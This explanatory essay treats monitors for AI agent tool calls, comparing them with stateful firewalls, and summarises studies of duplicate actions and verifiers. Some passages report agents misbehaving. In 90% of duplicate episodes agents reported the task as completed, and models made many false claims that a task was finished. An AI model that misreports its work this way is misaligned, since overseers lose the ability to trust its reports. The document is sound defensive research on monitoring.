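| Reserve the $80 as if the refund had worked | Nothing | The task may never finish |
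| Read the provider's records | Records that show every payment | Duplicates, if the request is still in flight |
| Wait, then read | A deadline after which an old request can't take effect | Delay |
| Repeat with the same idempotency key | A guarantee to carry out each key at most once | Very little while the key is valid |
| Compensate | A way to reverse a payment | The duplicate still happened, and the reversal can fail |
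| Ask a person | Someone who can find out what happened | Delay and staff time |

### Reserving the action

The most cautious option is to treat the refund as if it had succeeded. Ciliberto and colleagues' ledger does this for budgets, and Sankar and colleagues apply the idea to any single-use action. Before LeanGuard runs a tool, it records a dispatch reservation, which immediately makes a single-use action unavailable. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation, doesn't restore any quota the reservation used, and doesn't retry the action automatically.

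The reservation prevents duplicate refunds, but it can also leave a task unfinished. If the shop never learns whether the refund on order 17 went through, the $80 stays reserved and the customer may never get the money.

The broader the rule, the more actions an unknown outcome blocks. In the policy template for their attack tests, Sankar and colleagues also require that no earlier call is still unresolved. If a shop applied that rule to all its orders, one timeout would stop the agent from refunding anyone. If the rule covered only earlier calls on the same order, a timeout on order 17 would block refunds only for that order.

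### Reading the provider's records

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a small program around each tool that checks what happened before it retries. The check, called a verifier, tests the call's postcondition, which is what should be true if the call worked. It has three possible results:

- **True:** the postcondition holds.
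- **False:** the postcondition doesn't hold.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle it.

After an ambiguous reply, the program waits briefly and runs the verifier. If the result is "true", the program reports success and doesn't retry. If the result is "false", it sends the request again with the same key. If the result is "unknown", it waits and checks again, up to a fixed number of times.

The verifier has to test the whole postcondition. If it checks only that a refund record exists for order 17, it will accept a record with the wrong amount. If it reads a refunded amount of $0, a request may still be in flight, so it should return "unknown" rather than "false" unless the provider has ruled that out.

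The published algorithm returns "failure" when it runs out of attempts, even if every check came back "unknown". If a monitor used that result to record the refund as failed, it would rule out the states in which the provider had paid, and could then permit a second $80 refund.

#### The experiment

Mansoor and colleagues tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. They injected timeouts, delayed records, partial writes and conflicts at three levels, with 25 runs per condition and 300 in total.

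| Task and fault level | Success: retry at once | Success: verify first | Duplicates: retry at once | Duplicates: verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
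| Record invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Duplicates fell with the verifier in all six conditions, and the drop was statistically significant in four. The comparison favors the verifier, though, because the agents without it were told to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Even with the verifier, many duplicates remained at the higher fault levels. At the high level, every activation run counted as a success although 20% contained a duplicate, so the success rate alone doesn't reveal the duplication.

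A separate test on the activation task compared three policies. Retrying immediately gave about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Verifying and then retrying gave 72% success and 28% duplicates. Verifying and never retrying gave 80% success and 20% duplicates. The benefit seems to come from the check, while each retry adds another chance of a duplicate or a new fault.

#### When the request is still in flight

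*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows more precisely where reading stops working. Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Across 25,930 episodes, Li varied the model (nine in total), the program that runs the model, the services' support for idempotency keys, the method of recovering from errors, and the fault. Li used a log of what each service did to check whether any action had happened twice.

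If the service had carried out the request and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked for its effect before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. If the request was still in flight, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked, correctly found no effect yet, and sent the request again. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 25%.

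Li also measured how much of the variation in duplicates each factor explained. When a lookup could show whether the call had taken effect, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation. When it couldn't, the model accounted for 8% and the tool's features for 81%. Better models therefore help with missing replies but do little for requests still in flight.

### Waiting for a deadline

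Li proves that reading alone can't solve the problem of requests in flight. The proof again compares two histories that look the same to the system. In the first, the network has lost the request, so the system must eventually resend it, say within *T* minutes, to finish the task. In the second, the request is in flight for longer than *T* plus any delay in the provider's records. The system has the same evidence as in the first, so it resends the request and the customer gets two refunds.

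The system can resolve the unknown outcome with the kind of deadline described earlier, but it must also allow for any lag in the provider's records. If a request sent at 10:00 has a ten-minute deadline and the records can be up to three minutes behind, a reading of $0 proves that the request failed only if the system takes it after 10:13.

In LIMBO, 123 agents that didn't know the deadline waited at least a minute before resending a request that was still in flight, and all 123 caused a duplicate. Nearly all had waited as long as the documented lag in the records, but they counted from the error message, before the service had carried out the request.

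Li then tested fixed waiting times with four models. In one version, every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Success here means the agent finished the task and no action happened twice.

| Policy | 90-second delay: success | Average minutes | 40 s to 2 h delay: success | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
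| Wait 1 minute, then read | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then read | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then read | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then read | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Every write accepts an idempotency key | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting works very well when the deadline is short and known, slightly better than keys did as agents actually used them. When delays can be long, waiting takes nearly an hour per episode and still fails in about one case in six. None of LIMBO's tools document a deadline, and Li notes that few real tools do.

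### Repeating with the same idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier that the shop sends with a request. If the provider receives the same key again, it doesn't repeat the payment and returns the original result instead. Here is what a second $80 request would do to order 17 in each possible state:

| What happened to the first request | Total after a request with a new key | Total after a request with the same key |
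|---|---|---|
| Lost | $80 | $80 |
| In flight | $160 | $80 |
| Paid | $160 | $80 |

If the system retries with the same key, the total ends at $80 in every state in *K*, so the call passes the strict test even though nobody knows what happened to the first request. If the second attempt also times out, the system can safely send the request a third time. Li proves that repeating the request with the same key until a reply arrives carries out the action exactly once.

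The monitor also has to recognize the repeat as the same refund. If it added another $80 to its reservation, the total would come to $160 and it would refuse a harmless call.

#### What the key requires

The provider has to record the key when it accepts the first request and check for it before paying a repeat, even if the first request is still in a queue. It also has to keep the key, because if it deletes keys after 24 hours, a later repeat counts as a new refund, and the monitor must refuse it unless other evidence establishes the outcome of the first one. The repeat must also use the same arguments. LIMBO's billing service follows the payment company Stripe, which rejects a repeated key with a different amount.

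The shop must send the key on the first attempt. In a version of LIMBO where every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents re-sent a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these caused a duplicate. Another 56 times, they repeated a request that had carried no key on the first attempt, and 68% of those repeats caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

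A key sent in advance also protects against the network delivering one request twice. The reply still reports success when this happens, so the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate. When few tools accepted keys, the six strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these episodes.

#### Who should attach the key

Small differences in wording can make models mishandle keys. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key along with an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when they called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

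The monitor can avoid this by creating the key itself, storing it with the reservation and replacing any key the model writes. It should assign one key to each intended refund. Mansoor and colleagues instead compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its arguments and a block of time. If the shop recomputed that key for each proposal, a retry in the next block of time would get a new key and might pay the customer twice. Two genuine $40 refunds on order 17 in the same block would also get the same key, so the customer would receive only one.

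Ordinary network software can also resend requests automatically, without notifying the model or the monitor. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes that finished without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. The shop should either turn these retries off or ensure they carry the same key as the original request.

### Compensating

Compensation means repairing the result of one action with another. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the idea in 1987 for long database transactions. They divided a transaction into steps and gave each step an action to reverse it, an arrangement they called a saga.

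If the provider has paid the refund for order 17 twice, the shop could charge the customer's card $80 to recover the extra refund, but the card might be declined, the customer might object, or the charge could itself time out. LIMBO counts a second payment as a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because the money did move. A monitor that enforces the $120 limit should also count both refunds. Their $160 total breaks the limit even if the shop later recovers $80, so the monitor should not permit the second refund just because the shop might be able to reverse it.

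Compensating for an action before its outcome is known can make things worse. If the network lost a request to refund a customer $80 and the shop then charges the customer $80 to "undo" the refund, the customer has paid back money they never received.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, set conditions that avoid the worst of these problems. The original effect must be reversible, and reversing it must be part of the approved task. No later step that depends on it may have taken effect or be in progress. For example, if the agent has already emailed the customer that the refund has been paid, reversing the refund would make the email false, and the email can't be unsent. The check must also allow for the compensation's own result being delayed or unknown.

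### Asking a person

Asking a person helps only if they can get information that the monitor can't. The shop's staff might phone the provider and learn that the 10:00 request is still in a queue. In LIMBO, a simulated operator could look up what had happened to any failed write, and replied after 15 simulated minutes.

A lookup that can't detect requests in flight was worse than no lookup, because agents often failed to ask the operator when the lookup seemed to show whether the action had happened. Across several faults in which the service had carried out the action or would do so later, the strongest models duplicated 28% of ordinary writes with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with a delayed one. They duplicated only 13% of writes with no lookup, because they asked the operator in 87% of those episodes.

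Safety software can have the same effect. Li tested a guard that told the model the guard would check before any repeat. With requests still in flight, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check couldn't detect the in-flight requests either.

Staff also can't rely on the agent's final report to find cases that need attention. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The monitor should therefore pass these cases to staff itself. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handoff include the original requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the actions still allowed. For order 17, staff would get the request's identifier and the three possibilities, not just a message that the refund failed.

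### Turning a refusal into a request for evidence

A bare refusal leaves the agent to guess what would help. He and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Admission Control*, describe a monitor that specifies the missing evidence. It finds each requirement satisfied, violated or unknown, and equally strong evidence on both sides counts as unknown. For order 17, the request to the agent might contain:

- **Fact needed:** the provider has finished with refund request 1.
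- **Accepted evidence:** the provider's final status for that request.
- **Scope:** order 17, request 1.
- **Maximum age:** one minute.

A reading of the refund total would be the wrong kind of evidence, however many times the agent repeated it.

The monitor has five possible decisions. It permits the call if every requirement is satisfied and denies it if one is violated. If evidence is missing, it defers the call and returns the request. If the missing item is an approval, it passes the case to an authorized person. If it can't finish within its limits on time, cost or number of attempts, it aborts. With a limit of three attempts, for example, an agent that received no final status three times would have to stop, and the refund would stay reserved. After each new piece of evidence, the monitor evaluates the whole call again, since an earlier reading may be out of date.

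He and Yu tested the design on simulated database failovers, in which an agent switches a service to a standby copy of its database. They used 13 scenarios with 30 variants each, or 390 trials. The monitor completed 120 without harm. A version that refused instead of requesting missing evidence completed 90, also without harm. The difference came entirely from one scenario, where the evidence was available but the agent hadn't collected it. In another scenario, the action was safe but the source of evidence was down, and both versions refused all 30 trials.

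A simpler program that reread the live state before acting also completed 120, so He and Yu's results don't show that their design gets more work done than a good live check. But the simpler program caused harm in 30 trials of a scenario where three approvals depended on the same faulty source. The variants within a scenario differ mostly in names, so these results are closer to 13 observations than to 390.

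He and Yu's monitor also deals with lost replies cautiously. Each permission works once, and the monitor marks it as used before sending the request. In 30 trials where the failover succeeded but the reply was lost, the monitor recorded the outcome as ambiguous and didn't retry. If the system crashes just after marking the permission, the action never happens. As with a dispatch reservation, the design accepts some lost actions to prevent duplicates.

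### Choosing among the moves

The agent can often choose between reading the provider's records now, waiting five minutes before reading them, and working on another part of the task. Zhu and colleagues treat this choice as a planning problem with a fixed deadline and a limited budget.

#### The set of supported states

Their controller keeps a set of supported states, *B*, which plays the same role as *K*. The controller updates *B* in the same way after each action and observation, except that an action leads from each state to only one new state, because each state already includes how every later attempt will turn out and how long it will take. For order 17, *B* might begin with three states: the request is lost, it will take effect at 10:05, or the provider has already paid. A reading of $0 at 10:01 rules out the third state. Another reading at 10:06 leaves only one state, whatever the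 amount.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the true state remains in *B* after every update if it is in *B* at the start, the provider behaves as the model describes, and the controller keeps every state that predicts the full observation. After each action, the true state produces the observation that the controller receives, so the update can't remove it. If an observation fits no state in *B*, the controller stops with an error.

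#### The action check

Before each action, the controller works out what would happen in every state in *B* once all the requests in flight had taken effect. It rejects the action if this would add a violation in any state, however unlikely that state is. The planner uses the states' probabilities only to choose between safe actions. On order 17 at 10:01, the controller rejects a second refund with a new key because in one state the first request arrives at 10:05. It allows the same refund with the original key.

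The controller applies a similar test before it reports that a task is finished. The goal must hold in every state in *B* and keep holding as each pending request takes effect. Checking only the final result isn't enough because, if a cancellation and a new booking are both pending, the customer might end up with a booking but have none in between. If the provider gives no limit on when a request could take effect, the controller never reports the task as finished.

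#### Planning against simple rules

Zhu and colleagues wrote 20 small business tasks with 37 versions of what had really happened, and compared five policies that all used the same action check.

| Policy | Certified complete, of 37 | Fees (invented units) | Computing time for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 2 | 0 | 0.02 s |
| Read and wait before continuing | 28 | 191 | 0.13 s |
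| Fixed rules based on what the provider offers | 28 | 192 | 0.14 s |
| Choose the best single next step | 28 | 195 | 0.13 s |
| Plan up to six steps ahead | 28 | 188 | 9.53 s |

Planning ahead saved four units in fees compared with the fixed rules but took about 68 times as long to compute. An earlier version of the planner completed only 27 cases, because in one case it waited until it was too late to finish.

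All four active policies left the same nine cases unfinished. In three, the provider offered no way to look up the outcome. In two, requests took effect after the deadline, and in another two, a duplicate was already possible at the start. The remaining two failed because the provider didn't enforce an expired authorization or because the budget was too small. Careful planning couldn't make up for these limits, so simple rules look like the better choice for a shop.

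#### Advice to language models

In a second study, two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions. Each worked on 29 of the 37 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with both the evidence and the planner's recommended next action. The check still blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions.

| | Evidence only | With the planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified complete, of 58 | 9 | 30 |
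| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was finished | 218 | 76 |

The advice helped in 21 pairs of runs and hurt in none, a statistically significant difference. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test advice from the fixed rules, which might have helped just as much. On their own, those rules completed 28 of the 37 cases, so they completed at least 20 of these 29. Each model with advice completed 15, though the models were limited to eight proposals per case. For this kind of recovery, it may be better to let ordinary code act directly.

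The biggest limitation is that the controller starts with a complete list of how each request might turn out, including the possible delays and the results of later attempts. A real shop rarely knows this about its payment provider. If the list leaves out what happens, the retention proposition no longer applies, and the controller detects the omission only if an observation contradicts every state on the list.

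### Redesigning the tool

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, argues that the tool itself should make it possible to continue safely. Wang calls a situation ambiguous if two histories look identical through the tool but have no safe next action in common. A redesign can remove the ambiguity in two ways:

1. **Reveal what happened.** The payment provider could add a lookup that takes the identifier of the 10:00 request and returns "paid", "still waiting" or "cancelled for good".
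2. **Make one action safe in every case.** The provider could accept idempotency keys, or a refund with the condition "only if the total refunded is still $0". The system could then repeat the request without knowing what happened to the first.

Wang tested such changes by varying only the tool's interface while keeping the task, backend, fault and model the same. Wang ran the tests on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

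| Fault | What the better interface offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| An interruption during a request | A way to resume the same request | Recovery up 100 points |
| The agent's program lost its memory | A lasting record of the request | Recovery up 100 points |
| The reply was lost after the action took effect | Protection against repeating an effect | Duplicates down 56.9 points |
| Data or permissions changed before the write | Conditions checked during the write | Unsafe writes down 50.0 points |
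| The tool reported the wrong result | A check of the actual result | False final claims down 27.8 points |

The safety results also held in a smaller test on a real SQLite database. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe writes, while the better ones led to none.

These figures don't measure how often such faults occur, because every test was designed to trigger one. The two differences of 100 points are unsurprising, because without a lasting record, the only record of a request disappears with the program's memory and no model can recover it. The results that depend on the model's behavior are more informative. Checking the actual result reduced false claims by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success.

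Li recommends that tool standards include a common way to send an idempotency key, a status lookup for every write, and documented limits on how long requests and records can lag. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, already lets developers label a tool as safe to repeat. But that label is only advisory, so the monitor can't use it to prove that a second refund request on order 17 is harmless. To prove that, the shop needs a commitment from the provider that covers requests still in flight and states how long each key remains valid.

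## How does a stateful firewall decide which packets to pass?

A firewall filters packets, the small units in which networks carry data, as they pass between two networks, such as an office network and the internet. A packet's header gives the addresses of the sending and receiving machines, and usually a port number for each, which identifies the program communicating. Much of the internet's traffic uses TCP, a protocol that joins packets into a reliable two-way stream called a connection.

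A stateless filter checks each packet by itself. Suppose an office wants its staff to open websites but doesn't want outsiders to connect to its machines. The filter can let out packets addressed to port 443, which secure websites use. But it also has to let the websites' replies in, and it can identify them only by their headers. It could accept packets that come from port 443 and carry the ACK flag, which normally appears on every TCP packet after the first, but an attacker can easily send packets with both features.

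A stateful firewall also keeps a table of the connections it has observed. *Design and Performance of the OpenBSD Stateful Packet Filter (pf)* (Hartmeier, 2002) describes a typical filter, which first searches this table and passes any packet that belongs to a listed connection without checking it against the rules. Otherwise, the filter checks the packet against the rules, and a rule that passes the packet can also create a table entry. The rules therefore mostly control who may start a connection, and tightening one doesn't stop a connection already in the table. Searching the table is fast because search time grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

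Neira Ayuso explains in *Netfilter's connection tracking system* that Linux's tracking code labels packets but leaves filtering to the administrator's rules. The main labels are NEW, ESTABLISHED, RELATED (a new connection that the firewall expects because of an existing one) and INVALID. Even an INVALID packet gets through unless a rule drops it.

### One connection in the table

A laptop in the office, at address 192.0.2.20, opens a page on a web server at 203.0.113.80. TCP numbers every byte that each side sends, starting from an arbitrary value. An acknowledgment gives the number of the next byte that the receiver expects. The two machines begin with three packets, and Linux updates its entry after each one:

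| Packet | From | To | Sequence number | Acknowledgment | State of the entry | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN | 192.0.2.20, port 51514 | 203.0.113.80, port 443 | 2,718,400,000 | none | SYN_SENT | 2 minutes |
| SYN-ACK | 203.0.113.80, port 443 | 192.0.2.20, port 51514 | 914,200,000 | 2,718,400,001 | SYN_RECV | 1 minute |
| ACK | 192.0.2.20, port 51514 | 203.0.113.80, port 443 | 2,718,400,001 | 914,200,001 | ESTABLISHED | 5 days |

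The first packet matches no entry in the table, so the firewall checks it against the rules, which allow outgoing connections to port 443. Linux adds the entry only after the packet has passed all the rules, so a refused packet adds nothing to the table. It files the entry under both directions, so the server's reply matches even though its addresses and ports are swapped.

Now an attacker at 198.51.100.7 sends a packet from port 443 to the laptop's port 51514, with the ACK flag set. The stateless filter would have passed it. The stateful firewall finds no entry with that address, so it treats the packet as an attempt to start a new connection. No rule allows outsiders to do that, so the firewall drops the packet.

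### The window check

The attacker could instead forge the server's address, and the packet would then match the entry. van Rooij (1999), in *Real Stateful TCP Packet Filtering in Ip-filter*, made this harder by including sequence numbers and window sizes in the decision. A window is the number of further bytes that a receiver is currently willing to accept. If the laptop acknowledges byte *a* and announces a window of *w*, the server may send bytes up to *a* + *w* − 1. NPF, the packet filter in the NetBSD operating system, cites van Rooij for its first bound:

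> sequence number + length ≤ highest (acknowledgment + window) that the receiver has sent

Window tracking took a while to reach Linux. Kadlecsik (2000) posted a version for Linux in *TCP window tracking*. Hartmeier left the Linux filter out of a speed comparison because the version tested didn't check sequence numbers after the opening packets.

The current Linux code, by Russell, Kadlecsik and McHardy, loosens the first bound slightly, so that a packet only has to overlap the window. It applies four conditions. Suppose the server has sent 200,000 bytes since the connection opened, the laptop has acknowledged all of them with a window of 64,000, and the laptop has sent 500 bytes. A packet from the server with sequence number *s*, length *n* and acknowledgment *a* must then satisfy:

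| Purpose | Condition in this example |
|---|---|
| The data is not too far ahead | *s* ≤ 914,400,001 + 64,000 = 914,464,001 |
| The data is not too old | *s* + *n* ≥ 914,400,001 − 64,000 = 914,336,001 |
| The packet acknowledges only data that the firewall has observed | *a* ≤ 2,718,400,501 |
| The acknowledgment is not too old | *a* ≥ 2,718,400,501 − 66,000 = 2,718,334,501 |

A forged packet with sequence number 1,500,000,000 fails the first condition, and Linux labels it INVALID. Failing the second condition is less suspicious, because an honest server resends data when an acknowledgment is lost. In that case, Linux leaves its record unchanged and doesn't label the packet INVALID.

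For a packet of 1,000 bytes, about 129,000 of the 4.29 billion possible sequence numbers satisfy the first two conditions. An attacker who knows the addresses and ports but must guess the sequence number has about one chance in 33,000 per packet, before the acknowledgment check. With a window of a million bytes, the chance rises to about one in 2,100. *Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks* (Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal, 2010) says guessing had become a practical concern because of larger windows and longer connections. The check does not stop an attacker who can read the traffic and copy the right numbers.

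Without a window check, a forged packet can also corrupt the firewall's record. The slides *TCP state + window tracking* give an example with a FIN, the packet that a machine sends when it has no more data to send. An attacker forges a FIN that appears to come from the laptop but has the wrong sequence number. The server ignores it, but the firewall marks the laptop's side as closed and blocks the laptop's next packets, even though the connection is still open on both machines.

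### Timeouts

A firewall can't keep entries forever, because each one takes up memory and lets matching packets through. TCP machines normally announce the end of a connection, but a machine that crashes or loses power announces nothing. To the firewall, its connection looks the same as one where both sides are simply quiet. The only remedy is a time limit. These are some of the defaults in the Linux kernel documentation's *Netfilter Conntrack Sysfs variables*:

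| Situation | Entry expires after |
|---|---|
| TCP: opening packet sent, no reply yet | 2 minutes |
| TCP: connection established | 5 days |
| TCP: data sent but not acknowledged | 5 minutes |
| TCP: first FIN observed | 2 minutes |
| TCP: connection reset | 10 seconds |
| UDP: first packets | 30 seconds |
| UDP: continuing exchange | 2 minutes |
| Protocols that Linux doesn't recognize | 10 minutes |

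The five-day timeout is long because deleting the entry for a live connection can disrupt someone's work. An engineer may leave a remote login open over a weekend and expect it to respond on Monday. The five-minute limit for unacknowledged data lets the firewall remove many dead connections much sooner, since a crashed machine stops acknowledging data. But if both sides go silent after their last acknowledgment, the entry can remain for the full five days.

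### UDP and expected connections

UDP is a simpler protocol with no handshake, sequence numbers or closing packet, so the firewall has to construct something like a connection from addresses, ports and time. If the laptop sends a UDP packet from port 40000 to a name server's port 53 to look up a website's address, the firewall creates a 30-second entry that will match a packet from that server's port 53 to the laptop's port 40000. Hartmeier's pf also sets a short time limit after the first packet and extends it when a reply arrives.

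This works well for legitimate traffic but gives weaker protection than TCP tracking. While the entry lasts, anyone who can forge the server's address and knows the two ports can get a packet to the laptop. The firewall has no window to check the packet against, so the laptop's software has to detect the forgery.

Some programs need a second connection that the firewall cannot match to an existing entry in its table. In FTP, an old protocol for transferring files, the two machines exchange commands on one connection and use them to agree on a port for the data. Linux can use a helper, code that reads the port from those commands and records an expectation of a second connection. If that connection opens before the expectation expires, Linux labels it RELATED, and a rule can allow it without opening thousands of ports to everyone. The helper cannot read the port if the first connection is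 encrypted.

### Strict tracking and adopted connections

If the firewall restarts, its table is empty but the laptop's connection is still open. The laptop's next packet carries an ACK flag and data, and no entry matches it. The firewall can then follow one of two policies.

Under strict tracking, only a SYN can create a TCP entry. NPF's *Stateful filtering* describes this as the default for rules that create entries. The firewall therefore blocks the laptop's packet, and the user has to reconnect. This is the fail-closed choice, and a restart breaks every open connection unless the firewall has saved its table.

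By default, Linux starts tracking connections that are already under way. The first ACK it sees moves the new entry straight to ESTABLISHED, a step marked "Assumed" in a code comment. The administrator's rules still apply, so an outsider can't get into an office network that blocks new incoming connections just by sending an ACK. Those rules can also interrupt an existing connection. If the server sends the next packet, it looks like an outsider starting a connection, and the rules block the server's packets until the laptop sends something.

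Adoption also weakens the window check. The two machines may have agreed in their opening packets to multiply all window sizes by a fixed factor, and a firewall that missed those packets doesn't know the factor. Linux therefore marks the adopted connection for liberal checking, which means it no longer rejects data for being outside the window. This makes it easier to forge packets into an adopted connection than into one the firewall followed from the start. Administrators can turn adoption off with a single setting, which seems worthwhile where restarts are rare and the machines behind the firewall are sensitive.

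### What the firewall can't observe

A packet can still get lost after the firewall observes it. According to a comment in the Linux code about this problem, the tracker always tries to "guess the state of the current sender".

A wrong guess can block a legitimate packet. In another example from the 2002 slides, the laptop sends a FIN and the server answers with its own. The firewall passes the answer and marks the connection as closing, but the answer never reaches the laptop. The server resends it, and a firewall that treats the exchange as finished blocks the second copy. Linux's current table allows for this by keeping the entry in the same state when a FIN arrives again.

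A later acknowledgment can show that the data arrived. If the laptop sends acknowledgment number 914,400,001, its TCP software must have received every byte before that number. The acknowledgment doesn't show that the browser has used the data. If no acknowledgment comes, the outcome is unknown, as it was for the refund request that timed out.

#### Working backward from the packets

Bhargavan, Chandra and colleagues (2001), in *What Packets May Come*, studied what an outside monitor can conclude about a machine from its traffic. Their monitor is on the same local network and observes every packet that enters or leaves the machine, but it can't tell when the machine reads a packet, because incoming packets first wait in a buffer. If the buffer is full, the machine drops a packet that the monitor has already recorded. Their experiments showed that this could well happen under heavy load.

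Suppose packets *a*, *b* and *c* go in, and then *d* comes out. The machine may have sent *d* after reading all three, or before reading any of them, and it may never have received *b*. The general method keeps every possible explanation, much as the test over *K* keeps every possible state:

1. When a packet goes in, add explanations in which the machine has read it, has lost it, or has not reached it yet.
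2. When a packet comes out, discard every explanation in which the protocol would not have allowed it.
3. Report a fault only if no explanation is left.

For example, a sender splits a file into numbered segments, and the monitor sees segments 1, 2 and 3 pass on their way to the receiving machine. The machine then sends an acknowledgment numbered 3, meaning that it expects segment 3 next. This is not a fault, because segment 3 may be lost or still in the buffer. An acknowledgment numbered 5 would be a fault, because it would mean the machine had received segment 4, which the monitor has not seen. Linux's third window condition relies on the same reasoning.

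The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of packets, so Bhargavan and colleagues looked for rules that a monitor can check with less work. One TCP rule requires at least one acknowledgment for every two segments. If no packets get lost, the monitor needs only two counters, which track the fewest and the most segments that could still be waiting for acknowledgment. After five segments and two acknowledgments, each of which covers one or two segments, between one and three are waiting. The monitor reports a fault if the lower count is more than the machine could be holding, or if an acknowledgment arrives when the upper count is zero.

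Here is how the cost compares for three TCP rules, where *B* is the size of the buffer that the monitor must allow for and *W* is the size of the receiver's window, both in packets:

| Rule for the receiver | Work per step, no hidden loss | Work per step, with hidden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge at least every second segment | Constant | Constant |
| Never send a lower acknowledgment number than before | Constant | Constant |
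| Acknowledge exactly the unbroken run of segments received | About *B*² | Up to about 2ᵂ · *B*² · 2ᴮ |

When *B* and *W* are both 10, the last row rises from about 100 steps to about 105 million. These are upper limits, and a better algorithm might take fewer steps, but they help explain why a firewall that handles thousands of packets a second checks broad ranges of numbers instead of trying to reconstruct what each machine has received.

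#### One packet, two readings

Even if a packet arrives, the receiver may interpret it differently from the firewall. Networks sometimes split a packet into fragments, and an attacker can make two fragments overlap with different contents. Hartmeier explains that some operating systems keep the older data and others keep the newer. Suppose the first fragment gives port 443, which the rules allow, and a later one overwrites this with port 22, which is used for remote logins. On a machine that keeps the newer data, the packet reaches a program the firewall was supposed to protect.

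The pf filter reassembles fragments and resolves any conflict before it passes the packet on. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, generalize this idea to a traffic normalizer, which rewrites ambiguous traffic so that the monitor and the receiver read it the same way.

### QUIC hides the end of a connection

QUIC is a newer protocol that runs over UDP and carries HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's protocol. Like TCP, it has connections and acknowledgments, but it encrypts most of the information a firewall would use to follow them. According to *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol*, a 2022 guide from the internet standards body IETF, a firewall can still recognize the opening handshake of QUIC's current version and detect that both sides took part. After that, it can't distinguish acknowledgments from data or tell a closed connection from one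 that has gone quiet.

The firewall therefore has to delete QUIC entries by timer, or remove the least recently used ones when it needs space. The IETF recommends waiting at least two minutes, although some networks delete entries after 30 to 60 seconds. Linux's default for a continuing UDP exchange is two minutes. For TCP, where the end of a connection is normally visible, the IETF recommends more than two hours. If a firewall deletes an entry too early, it drops the server's next packets without any error message, and the laptop detects the problem only when its own timer runs out.

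QUIC connections can also survive a change of address, for instance when a phone moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. Each connection has identifiers, but a machine that deliberately changes its address must also change its identifier. The two sides agree on new identifiers in encrypted messages, so an outside observer can't use them to link the old address with the new one. The IETF advises against using the identifiers as keys in the firewall's table, because a change in the middle of a connection would make the firewall lose track of it. *QASM* (Selvam and Kulkarni, 2026) describes the same problem for other devices that track connections, including load balancers and rate limiters.

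Losing the window check matters less for QUIC than it would for TCP. The two ends of a QUIC connection have the keys, and once the handshake is complete, they discard most packets that fail a cryptographic check. They, rather than the firewall, protect against forged packets, so an attacker who guesses the right addresses and ports still can't insert data.

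## Where does the comparison with a firewall hold, and where does it fail?

A stateful firewall and a monitor for tool calls both judge a request by a record of earlier events, and both keep that record where the sender can't edit it. The parts match up roughly like this:

| Stateful firewall | Monitor for tool calls |
|---|---|
| Packet | Tool call |
| Connection | Session, or the thing the call acts on, such as order 17 |
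| State table | History and observed state |
| Opening handshake | Required earlier step, such as reading the delivery status |
| Expiry time of an entry | Maximum age of a reading |
| Packet that may have got lost after the firewall passed it | Call with an unknown outcome |
| Traffic over a link the firewall doesn't cover | Call made outside the monitor |

The comparison is looser in the handshake row than in the others. A completed handshake is itself good evidence that both machines took part, but the monitor must check what a completed lookup returned before the lookup proves anything about the parcel.

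### One protocol, many tools

TCP is a single public standard, so a firewall can use one tracker for web pages, remote logins and email. Tools share no such standard. A contract for refunds has to cover payments, deliveries and limits, and none of that helps with a tool that restarts a server. Sessions have no standard definition either. The Model Context Protocol became stateless in its July 2026 revision, as AWS notes, so a monitor needs its own way to decide which calls belong together.

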